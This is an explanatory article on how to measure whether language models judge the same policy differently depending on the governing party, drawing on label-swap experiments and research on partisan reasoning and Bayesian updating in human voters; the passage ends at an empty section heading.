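# Partisan asymmetry when language models judge whether a policy worked

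## What it means to ask a model whether a policy worked

A language model is a program that produces text in reply to text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models, and people ask them about politics, including whether a government policy worked. A model shows *partisan asymmetry* if its verdict on the same policy with the same outcome changes when only the named party or leader is different.

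Suppose a state adopts a hiring tax credit, a tax break for employers who create jobs, and over the next two years its unemployment rate falls from 6.1% to 4.9%. Someone gives a model these facts and asks whether the policy worked. In one version, a Democratic governor signed the credit into law; in the other, a Republican governor did, and the wording is otherwise identical. For the Democrat, the model answers that the credit seems to have helped along a strong recovery. For the Republican, it points out that unemployment was falling all over the country anyway. Either reply would be reasonable on its own, but the difference between them needs explaining because only the governor's party changed.

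The governors and numbers are invented, but the policy is real. A number of states adopted such hiring credits in response to the job losses of the Great Recession (Neumark and Grijalva, 2014, *State Hiring Credits and Recent Job Growth*).

A person who asks about an actual governor sees only one of the two replies, so ordinary use hides the difference. Estimates of how many people ask such questions depend on the survey's wording. The Pew Research Center's *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reported that about half of US adults use chatbots, but only 8% were using them for information about the midterm elections. Of that 8%, 71% were checking claims they had met elsewhere and 40% wanted suggestions on how to choose a candidate, according to the news report *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026).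 More people use chatbots for politics in general than for elections. In Verasight's *Views on AI in elections*, a March 2026 poll of 1,000 people, 24% said they use chatbots to fact-check political claims. McQue (2026) reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that some chatbots have recommended candidates.

Few of these people feel able to catch a slanted answer. Only 20% of the adults in AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026) said it is easy to verify whether AI-generated information is accurate. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) gives some evidence that a chatbot persuades less when people think it is politically biased, so a slant they don't notice is presumably more persuasive.

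### Four judgements inside "it worked"

The question "Did the policy work?" contains at least four questions: what happened (*fact*), whether the policy caused it (*cause*), who deserves the credit or blame (*credit*), and whether the result was worth having (*worth*). A party label, meaning the words identifying which party or leader enacted the policy, could affect a model's answer to any of them.

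Even though the question supplies the unemployment figures, a reply can present them differently depending on the governor's party. It could accurately describe the same fall in unemployment as 1.2 percentage points or as almost a fifth, which sounds more impressive. It might also question the figures under one governor, because the unemployment rate leaves out people who have stopped looking for work, but accept them under the other. Labels have a similar effect when they name a speaker. *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (2026) describes a 2018 study by Hanel and colleagues in which Democrats and Republicans agreed more with harmless aphorisms when a politician of their own party supposedly said them. It also describes work by Germani and Spitale, who found that four AI systems agreed less with policy statements when the prompt attributed them to "a person from China". Those experiments vary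 who made a claim, whereas the label in the hiring-credit question says who governed, so they give reason to suspect an effect there but don't establish one.

Judging whether the credit caused the fall in unemployment requires a guess about what would have happened without it. If unemployment in neighbouring states with no credit fell from 6.0% to 5.0% over the same two years, then a full point of the 1.2-point fall would probably have happened anyway, leaving at most 0.2 points to attribute to the credit. Research on actual hiring credits leaves plenty of room for disagreement about whether they work. Neumark and Grijalva (2013) found no positive effect on job growth for many of the types they examined in *The Employment Effects of State Hiring Credits*. But some designs do appear to have succeeded. The journal version of the study lists credits aimed at the unemployed, credits the state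 can take back when an employer misses its job targets, and refundable credits, which pay out even to a firm that owes too little tax to use them.

*Firm Responses to State Hiring Subsidies*, by Hyman, Freedman and colleagues, used a sharper method and also found a response, with firms expanding their activity in California. The state scores firms that apply for its Competes Tax Credit, and the study compared firms just above and just below a cutoff in those scores. These firms should closely resemble each other, so a later difference between them is much better evidence of cause than a before-and-after comparison. An honest reply to the hiring-credit question is therefore something like "possibly, depending on the design, but the fall in unemployment isn't enough to tell". Because the evidence is mixed, a model can lead with the disappointing studies when judging one party's credit and the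 encouraging ones when judging the other's, without citing anything false.

People who agree on what caused an outcome can still disagree about who deserves credit for it. The governor signed the bill, but the legislature passed it, a predecessor may have drafted it, and the central bank was setting interest rates at the same time. People can also disagree about motive. The theory paper *Implicit Incentive Provision with Misspecified Learning* (2025) discusses an "ultimate attribution error", in which partisans attribute their own politicians' successes to ability and the other side's to manipulation, such as a show staged to win votes. For example, they might say that their own governor "delivered jobs" and that the other side's "handed out tax breaks before an election". The bias reverses when the outcome is bad, so a judge who favours a party holds it more responsible for a fall in unemployment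 and less responsible for a rise.

Whether a policy was worth it is the judgement that properly depends on values. A hiring credit might create jobs at a cost in lost revenue that some voters would accept and others would not. The answer also depends on what the policy was for. In a report for the Public Policy Institute of California, David Neumark argued that hiring credits are likely to be the better tool for recovering from a recession, while subsidies to workers would do more about long-term unemployment once the labour market has recovered. A model could judge the Democrat's credit by jobs created and the Republican's by how much it helped the long-term unemployed. The two verdicts would then differ even though each reply, read alone, used a reasonable measure.

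A single overall score mixes all of this together. If the Democratic version gets a 4 out of 5 and the Republican version a 3, the missing point could come from either of two different faults. The model may have doubted a statistic, or it may have given the governor too little credit.

### The difference between two answers

To measure the asymmetry, a researcher writes a short description of a policy and its outcome (a *vignette*), asks about it twice with only the party label changed (a *label swap*), and puts both replies on the same scale, say from 1 for "clearly failed" to 5 for "clearly worked". Then:

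asymmetry = average of (score with the Democratic label − score with the Republican label)

The score is positive if the model judges the policy more favorably under the Democratic label and negative if it does so under the Republican label. It is averaged over many repetitions and vignettes.

In *Sánchez, Feijóo, or Abascal?*, Yeste, Greco and colleagues (2026) did this kind of subtraction on a large scale, with speakers instead of governors. They took 1,075 posts by the leaders of Spain's three main parties, removed the names of leaders and parties, and showed each post to a model four times, once with no author and once under each leader's name, regardless of who wrote it. The effect of a name is the score with the name minus the score without it. On a scale from −1 (reject) to +1 (support), adding Sánchez's or Feijóo's name lowered a post's score by 0.10, and adding Abascal's lowered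 it by 0.19.

The version with no author is useful because a gap between two labels can't show whether one party is getting a bonus or the other a penalty. If the hiring credit scores 4 under a Democrat, 3 under a Republican and 4 when the question names no governor, the gap looks like a penalty for the Republican. *Polistemics* (2026), which tests models as go-betweens for political information, varies this idea by replacing the real party names with labels such as "Party A" and leaving the evidence unchanged. Any difference between parties that remains after the replacement was not caused by the names.

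"With everything else fixed" is a strict condition, because many details of a test can affect its result. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026) collects findings that a model's measured political position can change with paraphrasing, the answer format, the order of the options, the user's identity and the model version. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) asked ten models matched questions that differed only in politically loaded terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". Changing the terms reversed which side the model supported in 16.9% of pairs for seven open-weight models (those whose developers publish the trained parameters) and in 4.2% for three closed models. So if a test describes a Democratic governor as signing a "hiring incentive" and a Republican governor as signing a "corporate tax break", any difference in the model's judgments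 could come from the wording rather than the party.

The definition also leaves open whether a gap is justified, because a governor's party can be real information about what else the state was doing. It leaves open, too, whether the answers accurately reflect what lies behind them, which they don't always do. In surveys of people, researchers use the term *expressive responding* for answers that are more partisan than the respondent's own perceptions.

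### Why one pair proves little

The text that goes into a model is the *prompt*. It often begins with standing instructions from whoever runs the service (the system prompt), followed by the user's question. From the prompt, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the reply is complete, which is called *sampling*. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) explains that the draw is random when a setting called temperature is above zero, and that at zero the software should always take the most likely token.

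A model can therefore give different answers to the same question. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues repeated identical political prompts five times and scored the free-text replies on a five-point scale. For the closed models, the highest and lowest of the five scores differed by a little over half a point on average. Replies to the same prompt fell on opposite sides of the midpoint in at most 4.3% of cases for those models, but in up to 17.4% for the open-weight Qwen 3.6 27B.

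Half a point matters a lot when the effect in question may be smaller. If the scores follow a bell curve, an average range of 0.55 over five runs corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.24, and the difference between two single replies then has a standard deviation of about 0.33. Suppose the true asymmetry on the hiring credit is 0.1 points in the Democrat's favour. A single pair of replies would point the wrong way nearly four times in ten. The average of a hundred pairs has a standard error of about 0.033, and an asymmetry of 0.1 begins to stand out. (A hundred runs of one vignette still only describe that vignette. Hiring credits might be a peculiar case, which is why the average has to cover other policies too.)

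Setting the temperature to zero does not guarantee that a model will give the same reply each time. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes sending the same prompt about Richard Feynman to a model 1,000 times at temperature zero and getting 80 different replies. The replies were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". They differed because servers handle requests in batches. The size of the batch changes the order in which the chips add up numbers, and rounding makes the result depend on that order. With software that removed the dependence on batch size, all 1,000 replies matched.

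*GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of models' cultural values, cites Miller's warning that measuring at temperature zero, which makes answers repeatable, can bias the estimate. Suppose a model answers only "yes" or "no", and at ordinary temperature it says a policy worked in 55% of runs for a Democrat and 45% for a Republican. At temperature zero it would give the more likely answer every time, always "yes" for the Democrat and "no" for the Republican, so a ten-point gap would become a 100-point gap. If the shares were 95% and 55%, it would always say "yes" for both, and a forty-point gap would disappear.

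The probabilities come from training, which has two broad stages. In *pretraining*, developers adjust the model to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. That text presumably includes years of campaign coverage and partisan argument, along with any habits of praise and blame found in them. In *post-training*, developers adjust the model further, using example replies and ratings of its own replies, so that it follows instructions and behaves as they want. Either stage could create an asymmetry, and post-training could also reduce one. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues suggest that political associations in the training data may explain their vocabulary effects, but they say that identifying the stage responsible would require comparing the same model at successive points in its training.

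A prompt can also give the model a *persona*, a character to answer as. Yeste and colleagues used 791 personas, each with a short biography and a profile of values. Personas that placed themselves on the left penalised Sánchez's name least, and those on the right penalised Feijóo's least. This kind of experiment measures how the model simulates partisans' reactions, whereas the hiring-credit question, which has no persona, measures what an ordinary user would get. The two results can differ greatly, since large and opposite reactions from left and right personas may average out to almost nothing.

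Lastly, someone has to score the replies, and when there are thousands of them, another model, the *grader*, usually does it. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues used three graders, and on the closed models' replies any two of them agreed on whether a reply was for, against or neutral only 40% to 58% of the time. The average effects depended much less on the choice of grader. Using one grader alone moved them by an average of 0.09 points from the figure based on all three. Label swaps add another risk, because a grader that reads "the Republican governor" in a reply may have a partisan asymmetry of its own. Masking the party and the governor's name before grading removes the most obvious way for that asymmetry to affect the scores.

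## How partisanship changes people's judgements of government performance

Political scientists were measuring partisan asymmetry in people decades before language models could judge policies. They rarely had a test as clean as a label swap. Usually they compared Democrats' and Republicans' answers to the same question about a real government, then looked at how those answers changed when the other party took the presidency. More recently they have run experiments, which make it easier to distinguish disagreement about what happened from disagreement about who deserves the credit.

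### Whether things got better

In *The American Voter* (1960), a study of how Americans decide whom to vote for, Angus Campbell and colleagues wrote that identifying with a party raises a "perceptual screen" through which people tend to see what favours their own side. Morris Fiorina later argued instead that party loyalty is a "running tally" of how well each party has performed. On this view, people judge performance first, and their loyalty follows from those judgements. If Campbell and colleagues were right, loyalty also shapes the judgements.

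It is hard to tell from presidential ratings whether partisanship has biased people's judgement, because a Republican who approves of a Republican president's economic policy may simply like that kind of policy. *Beyond the Running Tally* (Bartels 2002) therefore uses questions with a right answer. In 1988, near the end of Ronald Reagan's presidency, interviewers for the National Election Studies asked Americans whether unemployment and inflation had got better or worse since 1980. Unemployment had fallen from 7.1% to 5.5% and inflation from 13.5% to 4.1%. Yet more than half of strong Democrats said that inflation had got worse, and fewer than 8% said it had got much better. Among strong Republicans, 13% said it had got worse and 47% said it had got much better.

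In 2000 the survey included similar questions about the eight years under Bill Clinton, a Democrat, and this time Republicans gave more negative answers than Democrats. The table gives Bartels's estimates of the average answer on a scale from −1 (much worse) to +1 (much better).

| Change asked about | Strong Democrats | Strong Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment, 1980 to 1988 | −0.12 | 0.60 |
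| Inflation, 1980 to 1988 | −0.25 | 0.39 |
| Budget deficit, 1980 to 1988 | −0.65 | −0.62 |
| National economy, 1992 to 2000 | 0.68 | 0.35 |
| Budget deficit, 1992 to 2000 | 0.46 | 0.21 |

These people were not randomly assigned to a party, so something other than partisanship could explain part of the gap. Democrats in 1988 may have known more people who were out of work, for example, but that would not explain why they were so wrong about inflation. A fixed difference between the two groups also would not make the gap reverse when the other party took the White House.

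The gap didn't appear on every question. In 1988 strong partisans on both sides agreed that the deficit had grown and that defence spending had gone up. The agreement on defence is easy to explain, since a Republican pleased with the military build-up and a Democrat dismayed by it both had reason to notice it. Partisanship didn't completely override the facts either, since even most strong Republicans said the economy had improved under Clinton.

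Such reversals still happen. According to PsyPost's *Expressive responding not to blame for partisan economic views after Trump win*, Democrats became much more negative about the economy after Donald Trump's victory and Republicans much more positive. (Whether people sincerely believe such answers is a separate matter, which survey researchers have tested by paying for correct ones.)

### Whether a number is large

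Two people can agree that unemployment fell by 1.2 points after a hiring credit and still disagree about whether that is a big fall. During the Iraq war, Gaines, Kuklinski and colleagues (2007), in *Same facts, different interpretations*, used panel studies, which question the same people repeatedly, to track separately what respondents believed about the war, how they interpreted those beliefs, and how well they thought the government was handling it.

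Most respondents held similar and fairly accurate beliefs about the facts but interpreted them differently. *Tides of Disagreement* (Parker-Stephen, 2013) describes the clearest example, in which respondents could call the number of American casualties small, moderate, large or very large. Republicans, whose party held the presidency, were far more likely to call the losses moderate, while Democrats were far more likely to call them very large. Respondents' opinions of how the war was handled followed these interpretations rather than their beliefs about the facts. Better-informed respondents were also better at interpreting the facts to protect their existing views. Research on "motivated numeracy" has since studied this pattern using arithmetic problems.

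Neither group is necessarily mistaken, because "large" has no fixed meaning for deaths in a war. Someone who thinks the war is pointless may reasonably consider a given number larger than someone who thinks it necessary would. Polling from the Korean War, which the US fought under a Democratic president, makes it less likely that the groups differed because Republicans were more comfortable with war under any president. In February 1951, Gallup found that 55% of Republicans called American involvement a mistake, compared with 43% of Democrats.

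People can't interpret facts however they like, though, and Parker-Stephen tested whether partisans disagree less when the facts leave less room for interpretation. He used 202 CBS News/New York Times polls from 1986 to 2011 to compare how people who identified with the president's party and people who identified with the other party rated the economy. He also combined employment, income, economic output and prices into a monthly score for how the economy was actually doing.

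In July 2006, employment and incomes looked good, but prices were rising and output was a little weak, so Republicans could point to the first two indicators and Democrats to the last two. In February 1998, all four indicators were favourable, so Republicans had much less basis for criticising the economy under Clinton. Across the whole period, the two groups disagreed most when the indicators were mixed and disagreed less when they all pointed the same way. The analysis left out independents and people who only lean towards a party, so this convergence occurred among committed partisans, whom one would expect to be the most stubborn.

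Some people dismiss inconvenient evidence by changing their minds about which evidence counts. The Conversation's *A tale of two GDPs* describes survey analyses in which partisans changed their account of how the economy works when the stock market contradicted their side's view of it. A judge of the hiring credit could likewise decide that the unemployment rate was never a good measure of jobs.

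Party leaders supply some of these interpretations. In *Perceiving the Unobservable*, Bisgaard (2016) reports a case from Denmark, where the centre-right government had been playing down the budget deficit. On 18 May 2010 it proposed spending cuts and suddenly presented the deficit as the country's chief problem. Bisgaard and Rune Slothuus happened to be running a panel survey, with two waves of interviews before the announcement and three after. Before the announcement, the government's supporters saw the deficit as less of a problem than the opposition's supporters did. Afterwards, the government's supporters became more worried and the gap effectively closed.

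The party changed its message between interviews, while the deficit stayed about the same. Bisgaard and Slothuus found similar results in an experiment that randomly assigned party messages to 417 people while the centre-left was in power. Partisans may therefore agree only because their leaders have started saying the same thing.

### Who gets the credit

The financial crisis left British voters little room to disagree about the state of the economy. Bisgaard used surveys of a new sample of people each month from 2004 to 2010, when Labour was in government. Respondents said how the economy had changed over the past twelve months and who or what affected it most, with the British government as one of the options.

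Before the crisis, Labour supporters had a much more positive view of the economy than Conservatives did. That difference disappeared after the run on the bank Northern Rock in September 2007, because both groups could see that things were bad. But Conservatives became more likely than they had been just before the crisis to name the British government as responsible, while Labour supporters became less likely to. The analysis uses more than 32,000 answers about the economy and roughly 18,500 about responsibility.

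A crisis affects everyone at once, so no unaffected group of Britons could serve as a comparison. *How Getting the Facts Right Can Fuel Partisan Motivated Reasoning* (Bisgaard, 2019) addresses this problem with four experiments, one in the United States and three in Denmark, that randomly gave participants either good or bad news about economic growth. The dissertation version reports a sample of 1,310 for the American experiment and between 499 and 796 for the Danish ones.

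Partisans on both sides accepted the news and revised their view of the economy in the same way. But supporters of the governing party held the government more responsible after good news than after bad, while supporters of the opposition did the reverse. The same pattern appeared when participants explained the state of the economy in their own words, so it didn't depend on a leading question about the president.

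In the American experiment, participants also rated arguments about whether President Obama was responsible for the economy. One argument was that a president can easily raise or lower government spending. Democrats found it much more convincing when the economic news was good than when it was bad, and Republicans found it more convincing when the news was bad. The argument is equally strong in both cases, since a president's control over spending doesn't depend on last quarter's growth.

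People who agree about the economy can still disagree greatly about how much credit a government deserves for it, because that also depends on what would have happened anyway. Two people who accept the same fall in unemployment after the hiring credit can make different guesses about what unemployment would have been without it. A more accurate unemployment rate would not settle their disagreement, because nobody can observe the same state over the same two years without the hiring credit. If unemployment had risen, the governor's supporter could have said that it would have risen further under anyone else.

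Bisgaard attributes much of the disagreement to this kind of ambiguity, since people can nearly always find a respectable reason why the government was or wasn't responsible. He also suggests that worse news might increase the disagreement, because when the economy is plainly terrible, a party's supporters can no longer deny it and have more to lose if their party takes the blame. His results are consistent with that, but he notes that the idea still needs to be tested with an experiment that varies how bad the news is.

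One of the Danish results is hard to explain if people are only defending their own party. Supporters of left-wing parties outside the governing centre-left coalition credited and excused the government much as its own supporters did, though they had no party in office to protect. They may have expected a left-leaning government to manage things well, and so credited it with good news and blamed bad news on others. These experiments don't show whether such an expectation can justify judging the parties differently, which is a question for the theory of evidence.

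In *Is the Government to Blame?* (2011), James Tilley and Sara Hobolt used survey experiments in Britain to compare how partisanship changes people's evaluations of government performance and their views on whether the government was responsible for it. Party loyalty had pervasive effects on views of responsibility and somewhat weaker effects on evaluations of performance. This fits Bisgaard's results, although the news in his experiments removed most of the room for disagreement about performance. People who are left to find their own facts, as Bartels's respondents were, can disagree a great deal about both performance and responsibility.

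In *Attributing Blame* (2008), Neil Malhotra and Alexander Kuo came closer to a label swap. They asked people to rank seven officials by how much blame each deserved for the deaths and property damage in New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina, and randomly varied whether respondents saw the officials' parties, job titles, or both. Party labels led people to blame officials of the opposing party more, while job titles led to more principled rankings based on each official's responsibilities.

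Bisgaard gave participants credible arguments about why the government was or wasn't responsible, but these did little to reduce the partisan pattern. Job titles seem to have helped more, perhaps because who was in charge of disaster relief is a fairly definite fact, whereas any argument about a president's influence over economic growth is open to dispute. A question about a hiring credit probably falls somewhere in between. Its writer could specify that the governor proposed the bill and ran the programme, but couldn't say how much the governor affected unemployment without giving away the answer.

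The officials in the Katrina experiment were real, so Malhotra and Kuo could show or hide a party label but could not plausibly change it. Thomas Rudolph avoided this problem in *Triangulating Political Responsibility* (2006) by using hypothetical officials and hypothetical state finances. Democrats and Republicans again disagreed about who was responsible, and because he assigned the party labels at random, officials' actual records could not explain the disagreement.

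The same tendencies appear outside experiments, in how people rate presidents. In *The Aggregated Consequences of Motivated Reasoning*, Lebo and Cassino (2007) examined fifty years of monthly approval ratings, separated by party. Inflation and unemployment barely changed presidents' ratings among their own partisans, but did change their ratings among other people. Partisans' approval of their own president is usually already high, so it has little room to rise in good times, but it could still fall in bad ones. Approval ratings don't show people's reasons, however. A loyal Republican whose rating doesn't change during a recession under a Republican president may deny the recession, blame someone else for it, or care more about judicial appointments. In an interview with the Niskanen Center, the political scientist Sean Freeder said that the economy's effect on support for presidents had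 been declining since the 1980s, and he blamed both misperception and selective credit.

### Whether a politician kept a promise

It seems easier to judge whether a politician kept a promise than whether a policy worked, because voters can compare what the politician said with what they did without working out what caused a change in unemployment. *The Influence of Partisanship on Assessments of Promise Fulfillment and Accountability* (Bonilla, 2024) cites one estimate from earlier research that elected officials keep about two thirds of their promises. Voters tend to expect them to keep fewer.

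Bonilla ran two survey experiments in which politicians kept or broke promises. The first was about immigration, on which the American parties disagree sharply, and the second added human trafficking, on which they largely agree. People distinguished between kept and broken promises only when the politician belonged to their own party.

Partisans noticed when their own politicians broke promises but didn't reward the other side's politicians for keeping them, so they weren't simply excusing everything their own side did. One innocent explanation for some of this is that a Democrat may see no reason to reward a Republican for keeping a promise to do something the Democrat opposes. That explanation works better for immigration than for trafficking, and responses on immigration were more partisan. But Bonilla found that partisanship affected judgements of accountability on both issues.

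The wording of the question also mattered. Respondents took promise-keeping into account when Bonilla asked about accountability, but not when she asked whether they approved of the politician. So someone can recognise that a governor delivered the promised tax credit without their general rating reflecting it. A researcher with only the ratings might conclude that the person had ignored the facts.

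### Reading performance data

A government's record often reaches people as a table of figures, such as waiting times at two hospitals. Researchers can construct the figures so that only one reading is correct, which makes it much easier to tell whether a difference between partisans is an error. Baekgaard, James and colleagues (2020), in *Citizens’ motivated reasoning about public performance*, gave people in the United States and Denmark a task of this kind, in which accuracy was the goal. They looked at whether party identity or a general preference for public or private services biased people's answers.

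Before the task, some participants received a prompt to think about politics, others received one about the need for health care, and a comparison group received none. Thinking about politics strengthened the influence of both party identity and the preference for public or private provision, while thinking about the need for care weakened it. People's skill with numbers presumably didn't change in the minute or so between the prompt and the task, so poor arithmetic alone doesn't explain the mistakes.

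In *Role of Evidence in Politics*, Martin Baekgaard, Julian Christensen and colleagues showed 954 Danish politicians figures on two suppliers of a public service and asked which supplier performed better. The politicians' existing attitudes influenced how they read the numbers, even though reading such figures is part of their job. In a further experiment, the researchers increased the amount of evidence while keeping the suppliers' relative performance the same. They expected that more evidence would eventually overcome the politicians' attitudes, but the attitudes had more influence instead. The extra figures may have given the politicians more to pick from, much as mixed economic news did for the partisans in Parker-Stephen's polls.

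Christensen and Moynihan found in *Motivated reasoning and policy information* that politicians relied more on their prior political attitudes when they had to justify their evaluations, and that they were harder to debias than the general public. Politicians may respond to a request for reasons by defending a position because their job involves doing so in public.

The suppliers in the experiments with Danish politicians were not political parties, so the experiments don't directly show how politicians respond to a table of results labelled with a rival's name. They do show that expertise and additional data do little to stop a label people care about from biasing their judgement.

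### Are left and right equally biased?

None of this shows whether one side is more biased. Peter Ditto, Brittany Liu and colleagues examined that question in *At Least Bias Is Bipartisan* (2019), a meta-analysis of 51 experiments with more than 18,000 participants. In each experiment, participants evaluated information that was identical except that one version suited their politics and the other went against them. For example, they might judge the quality of a study whose methods stayed the same while its conclusion changed.

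Liberals and conservatives both gave higher marks to the version that suited their politics. The average correlation between a version suiting a participant's politics and its getting a better evaluation was 0.235 for liberals and 0.255 for conservatives. Each correlation corresponds to a difference of roughly half a standard deviation, and the gap between the two groups was too small to distinguish from chance.

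In *False Equivalence* (2019), Jonathan Baron and John Jost replied that this conclusion doesn't follow. Most of the researchers behind those 51 experiments wanted to demonstrate bias, not compare left and right, so they tended to choose issues and materials that would provoke both sides. The average would then show similar bias on both sides. Baron and Jost also objected to the word "bias". Someone with good reason to believe something should be more suspicious of a study that contradicts it, and without a standard of accuracy we can't tell reasonable suspicion from prejudice. They preferred Jost's earlier conclusion, from separate research on how people think, that habits such as open-mindedness are more common among American liberals than among conservatives.

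In *Partisan Bias and Its Discontents* (2019), Ditto and colleagues replied that a fair comparison must give both sides similar motives and opportunities to be biased. Otherwise the result would depend on which side's sensitive issues the researchers had chosen. They added that the experiments covered issues central to American politics and that they had selected the designs least open to the objection about reasonable suspicion.

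Both sides have a point, partly because they are answering different questions. The meta-analysis is good evidence that liberals and conservatives respond about equally to equally unwelcome information. It doesn't show who ends up with more false beliefs, because that also depends on what information people come across and what their leaders tell them. Baron and Jost are right that equal averages in a set of hand-picked experiments don't settle that question. But a general difference in open-mindedness doesn't show that liberals would be fairer to a Republican governor, which has to be tested by measuring how people judge governors.

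The survey evidence on government performance does not settle which party is more biased either. Strong partisans differed more over unemployment under Reagan than over the national economy under Clinton, which could suggest that Democrats were more biased, though these were different questions about different periods. The budget deficit offers the closest comparison in Bartels's data, and it suggests the opposite, with almost no gap under Reagan and a clear one under Clinton. Perhaps Republicans were reluctant to give Clinton credit, or perhaps years of headlines about Reagan's deficits had made almost everyone aware of them by 1988.

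## When a different verdict for each party is justified

Baron and Jost objected that people can have good reason to doubt an unwelcome study, and a similar objection applies to tests that swap party labels. If a model rates a hiring credit more highly when a Democratic governor signed it, the model may be biased, or it may be using the governor's party to infer something missing from the question.

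### The argument that any difference is bias

The argument has three premises:

1. The two questions describe the same policy and the same outcome, and only the party label differs.
2. A verdict on whether a policy worked should change only in response to information about whether it worked.
3. A party label carries no information about whether a policy worked.

The argument concludes that a judge whose verdict changes with the label is responding to something irrelevant. Its weakest premise is that labels carry no information. A careful writer can make the first premise true, and few people would dispute the second.

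"A hiring credit" could be many policies, and some designs, such as refundable credits, seem to work better than others. If one party's governors choose those designs more often, the governor's party is a clue to the design. It may also be a clue to what else the state did in those two years, such as raising the minimum wage. These clues matter less as the description gets more detailed. For example, if the question already specifies that the credit is refundable, the governor's party adds no information on that point.

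Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, formally describe a problem with experiments on people that attribute the same information to a party the participant favors or one they oppose. The party label is meant to change only the participant's political motivation, but it also changes other things that affect reasoning. This violates *excludability*, the assumption that a treatment affects the outcome only through the route under study. Swapping the label can therefore show that it affects people's judgments, but not whether political motivation is the cause.

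People seem to use party labels partly as a substitute for missing details. In *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information*, Tappin and McKay found that telling people more about a policy weakened the influence of party cues, while getting them to think harder did not.

### What a Bayesian would do

Bayes' rule is the formula in probability theory for revising a belief in light of evidence. A *Bayesian* follows this rule, starting with a *prior* (the belief held before seeing the evidence) and revising it more when the evidence is stronger. In *Misperceptions About Perceptual Bias*, Gerber and Green (1999) argued that much of what political scientists had taken for partisan bias is consistent with this rule.

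They give the example of a manager who has reviewed an employee's work, spoken to a dozen co-workers and concluded that the employee is doing badly. One last co-worker then says the employee is very capable. The manager can reasonably suspect that this co-worker is a poor judge, even though the report is no less reliable on its face than the other twelve. But a Bayesian manager would still think slightly better of the employee afterwards. In Gerber and Green's model:

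new estimate = old estimate + w × (news − old estimate)

The weight w, which is between 0 and 1, is larger when the person is less sure of the old estimate and smaller when the news is less reliable. Two people can therefore read the same report and disagree without either being biased. They may also trust its source differently, or judge by different criteria, as when one voter cares whether a privatisation was fair and another whether it was efficient. Gerber and Green would infer bias only if two people who were equally unsure beforehand and trusted the source equally gave the news different weights.

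One test of this used presidential approval ratings from 1953 to 1988. If partisans ignore bad news about their own side, it should change their opinions less than those of independents. But year-to-year changes in approval among Democrats and Republicans had a correlation of 0.77, and neither group discounted bad news by an amount distinguishable from zero. With only 29 yearly changes, though, the estimates can't rule out that partisans ignored about a third of the bad news.

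Bartels thought the parallel movement was itself suspicious. By the formula above, news that both groups weigh equally closes a fraction w of the gap between them, so Democrats and Republicans who keep getting the same news should come to agree. He fitted a Bayesian model to panel data and found partisan bias.

In 2009 John Bullock argued that Bayesians don't have to agree more as they learn, and that disagreement among partisans is "never clear evidence of bias". Their views can move further apart if some people are surer than others. Suppose one voter rates a president's economic record at 60 out of 100, another rates it at 50, and a new report implies 80. The first voter is unsure, gives the report a weight of w = 0.5, and moves to 70. The second is confident, gives it a weight of w = 0.1, and moves to 53. The gap grows from 10 points to 17, though both voters followed Bayes' rule.

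Bullock's point makes it hard to show that voters are biased, because researchers rarely know how sure voters were beforehand or what news they saw. This is less of a problem when researchers write the evidence themselves and can make it as strong as necessary.

### How strong evidence narrows a justified gap

Suppose a judge thinks there is a 0.6 probability that a Democratic governor's hiring credit works and a 0.4 probability that a Republican's does. (These are made-up numbers, and the example works equally well with the parties reversed.) A *likelihood ratio* measures the strength of evidence by how many times more probable it is if the policy works than if it doesn't. Bayes' rule then says:

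odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

A fall in unemployment is weak evidence that a credit works. If unemployment falls in 80% of the states where the credit works and 40% of those where it doesn't, seeing a fall multiplies the odds that it works by 2. The Democrat's odds go from 1.5 (0.6 divided by 0.4) to 3, a probability of 0.75, and the Republican's go from 0.67 to 1.33, a probability of 0.57. A good randomised trial is much stronger evidence. If it would detect an effect 80% of the time when the credit works, and wrongly report one 4% of the time when it doesn't, a positive result multiplies the odds by 20.

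| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Democrat's credit works | Republican's credit works | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Unemployment fell | 2 | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.18 |
| Positive trial | 20 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.04 |

If a judge's score on a five-point scale rises evenly with its belief, the gap between the parties is about 0.7 points after the fall in unemployment and 0.15 after the trial. If the gap were still 0.7 points after the trial, it would need another explanation. The judge might be giving the same trial less weight for one party, or using a different standard of success. An audit should therefore vary the strength of the evidence.

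The strongest evidence in such a test has to be close to conclusive, because moderately strong evidence can widen a justified gap. With priors of 0.3 and 0.1, a likelihood ratio of 4 gives posteriors of 0.63 and 0.31, so the gap grows from 0.20 to 0.32. A ratio of 100 reduces it to 0.06.

Partisans seem to respond to evidence when it leaves little room for doubt. In *Little Room for Motivated Reasoning?*, Onishi (2026) studied Partygate, the scandal over gatherings in Downing Street during Britain's Covid lockdowns. A video about it came out unexpectedly during a nationally representative survey, so Onishi could compare people interviewed before and after. Even the governing party's supporters rated the government's performance lower afterwards. The evidence of misconduct and the responsibility for it were both clear, which is seldom true of a change in unemployment.

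*Motivated Reasoning and Democratic Accountability* (Little, Schnakenberg and Turner, 2022) separates two effects that wanting to believe something can have on voters. One is *divergence*, in which people with different preferences hold different beliefs. The other is *desensitization*, in which beliefs depend less on how well the politician performed. A reasonable prior of 0.6 can account for some divergence but not for much desensitization. If the trial above found no effect, the probability that the Democrat deserves credit should fall from 0.60 to 0.24. A judge who still put it at 0.55 would have barely updated on the result.

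### Whether the prior is justified

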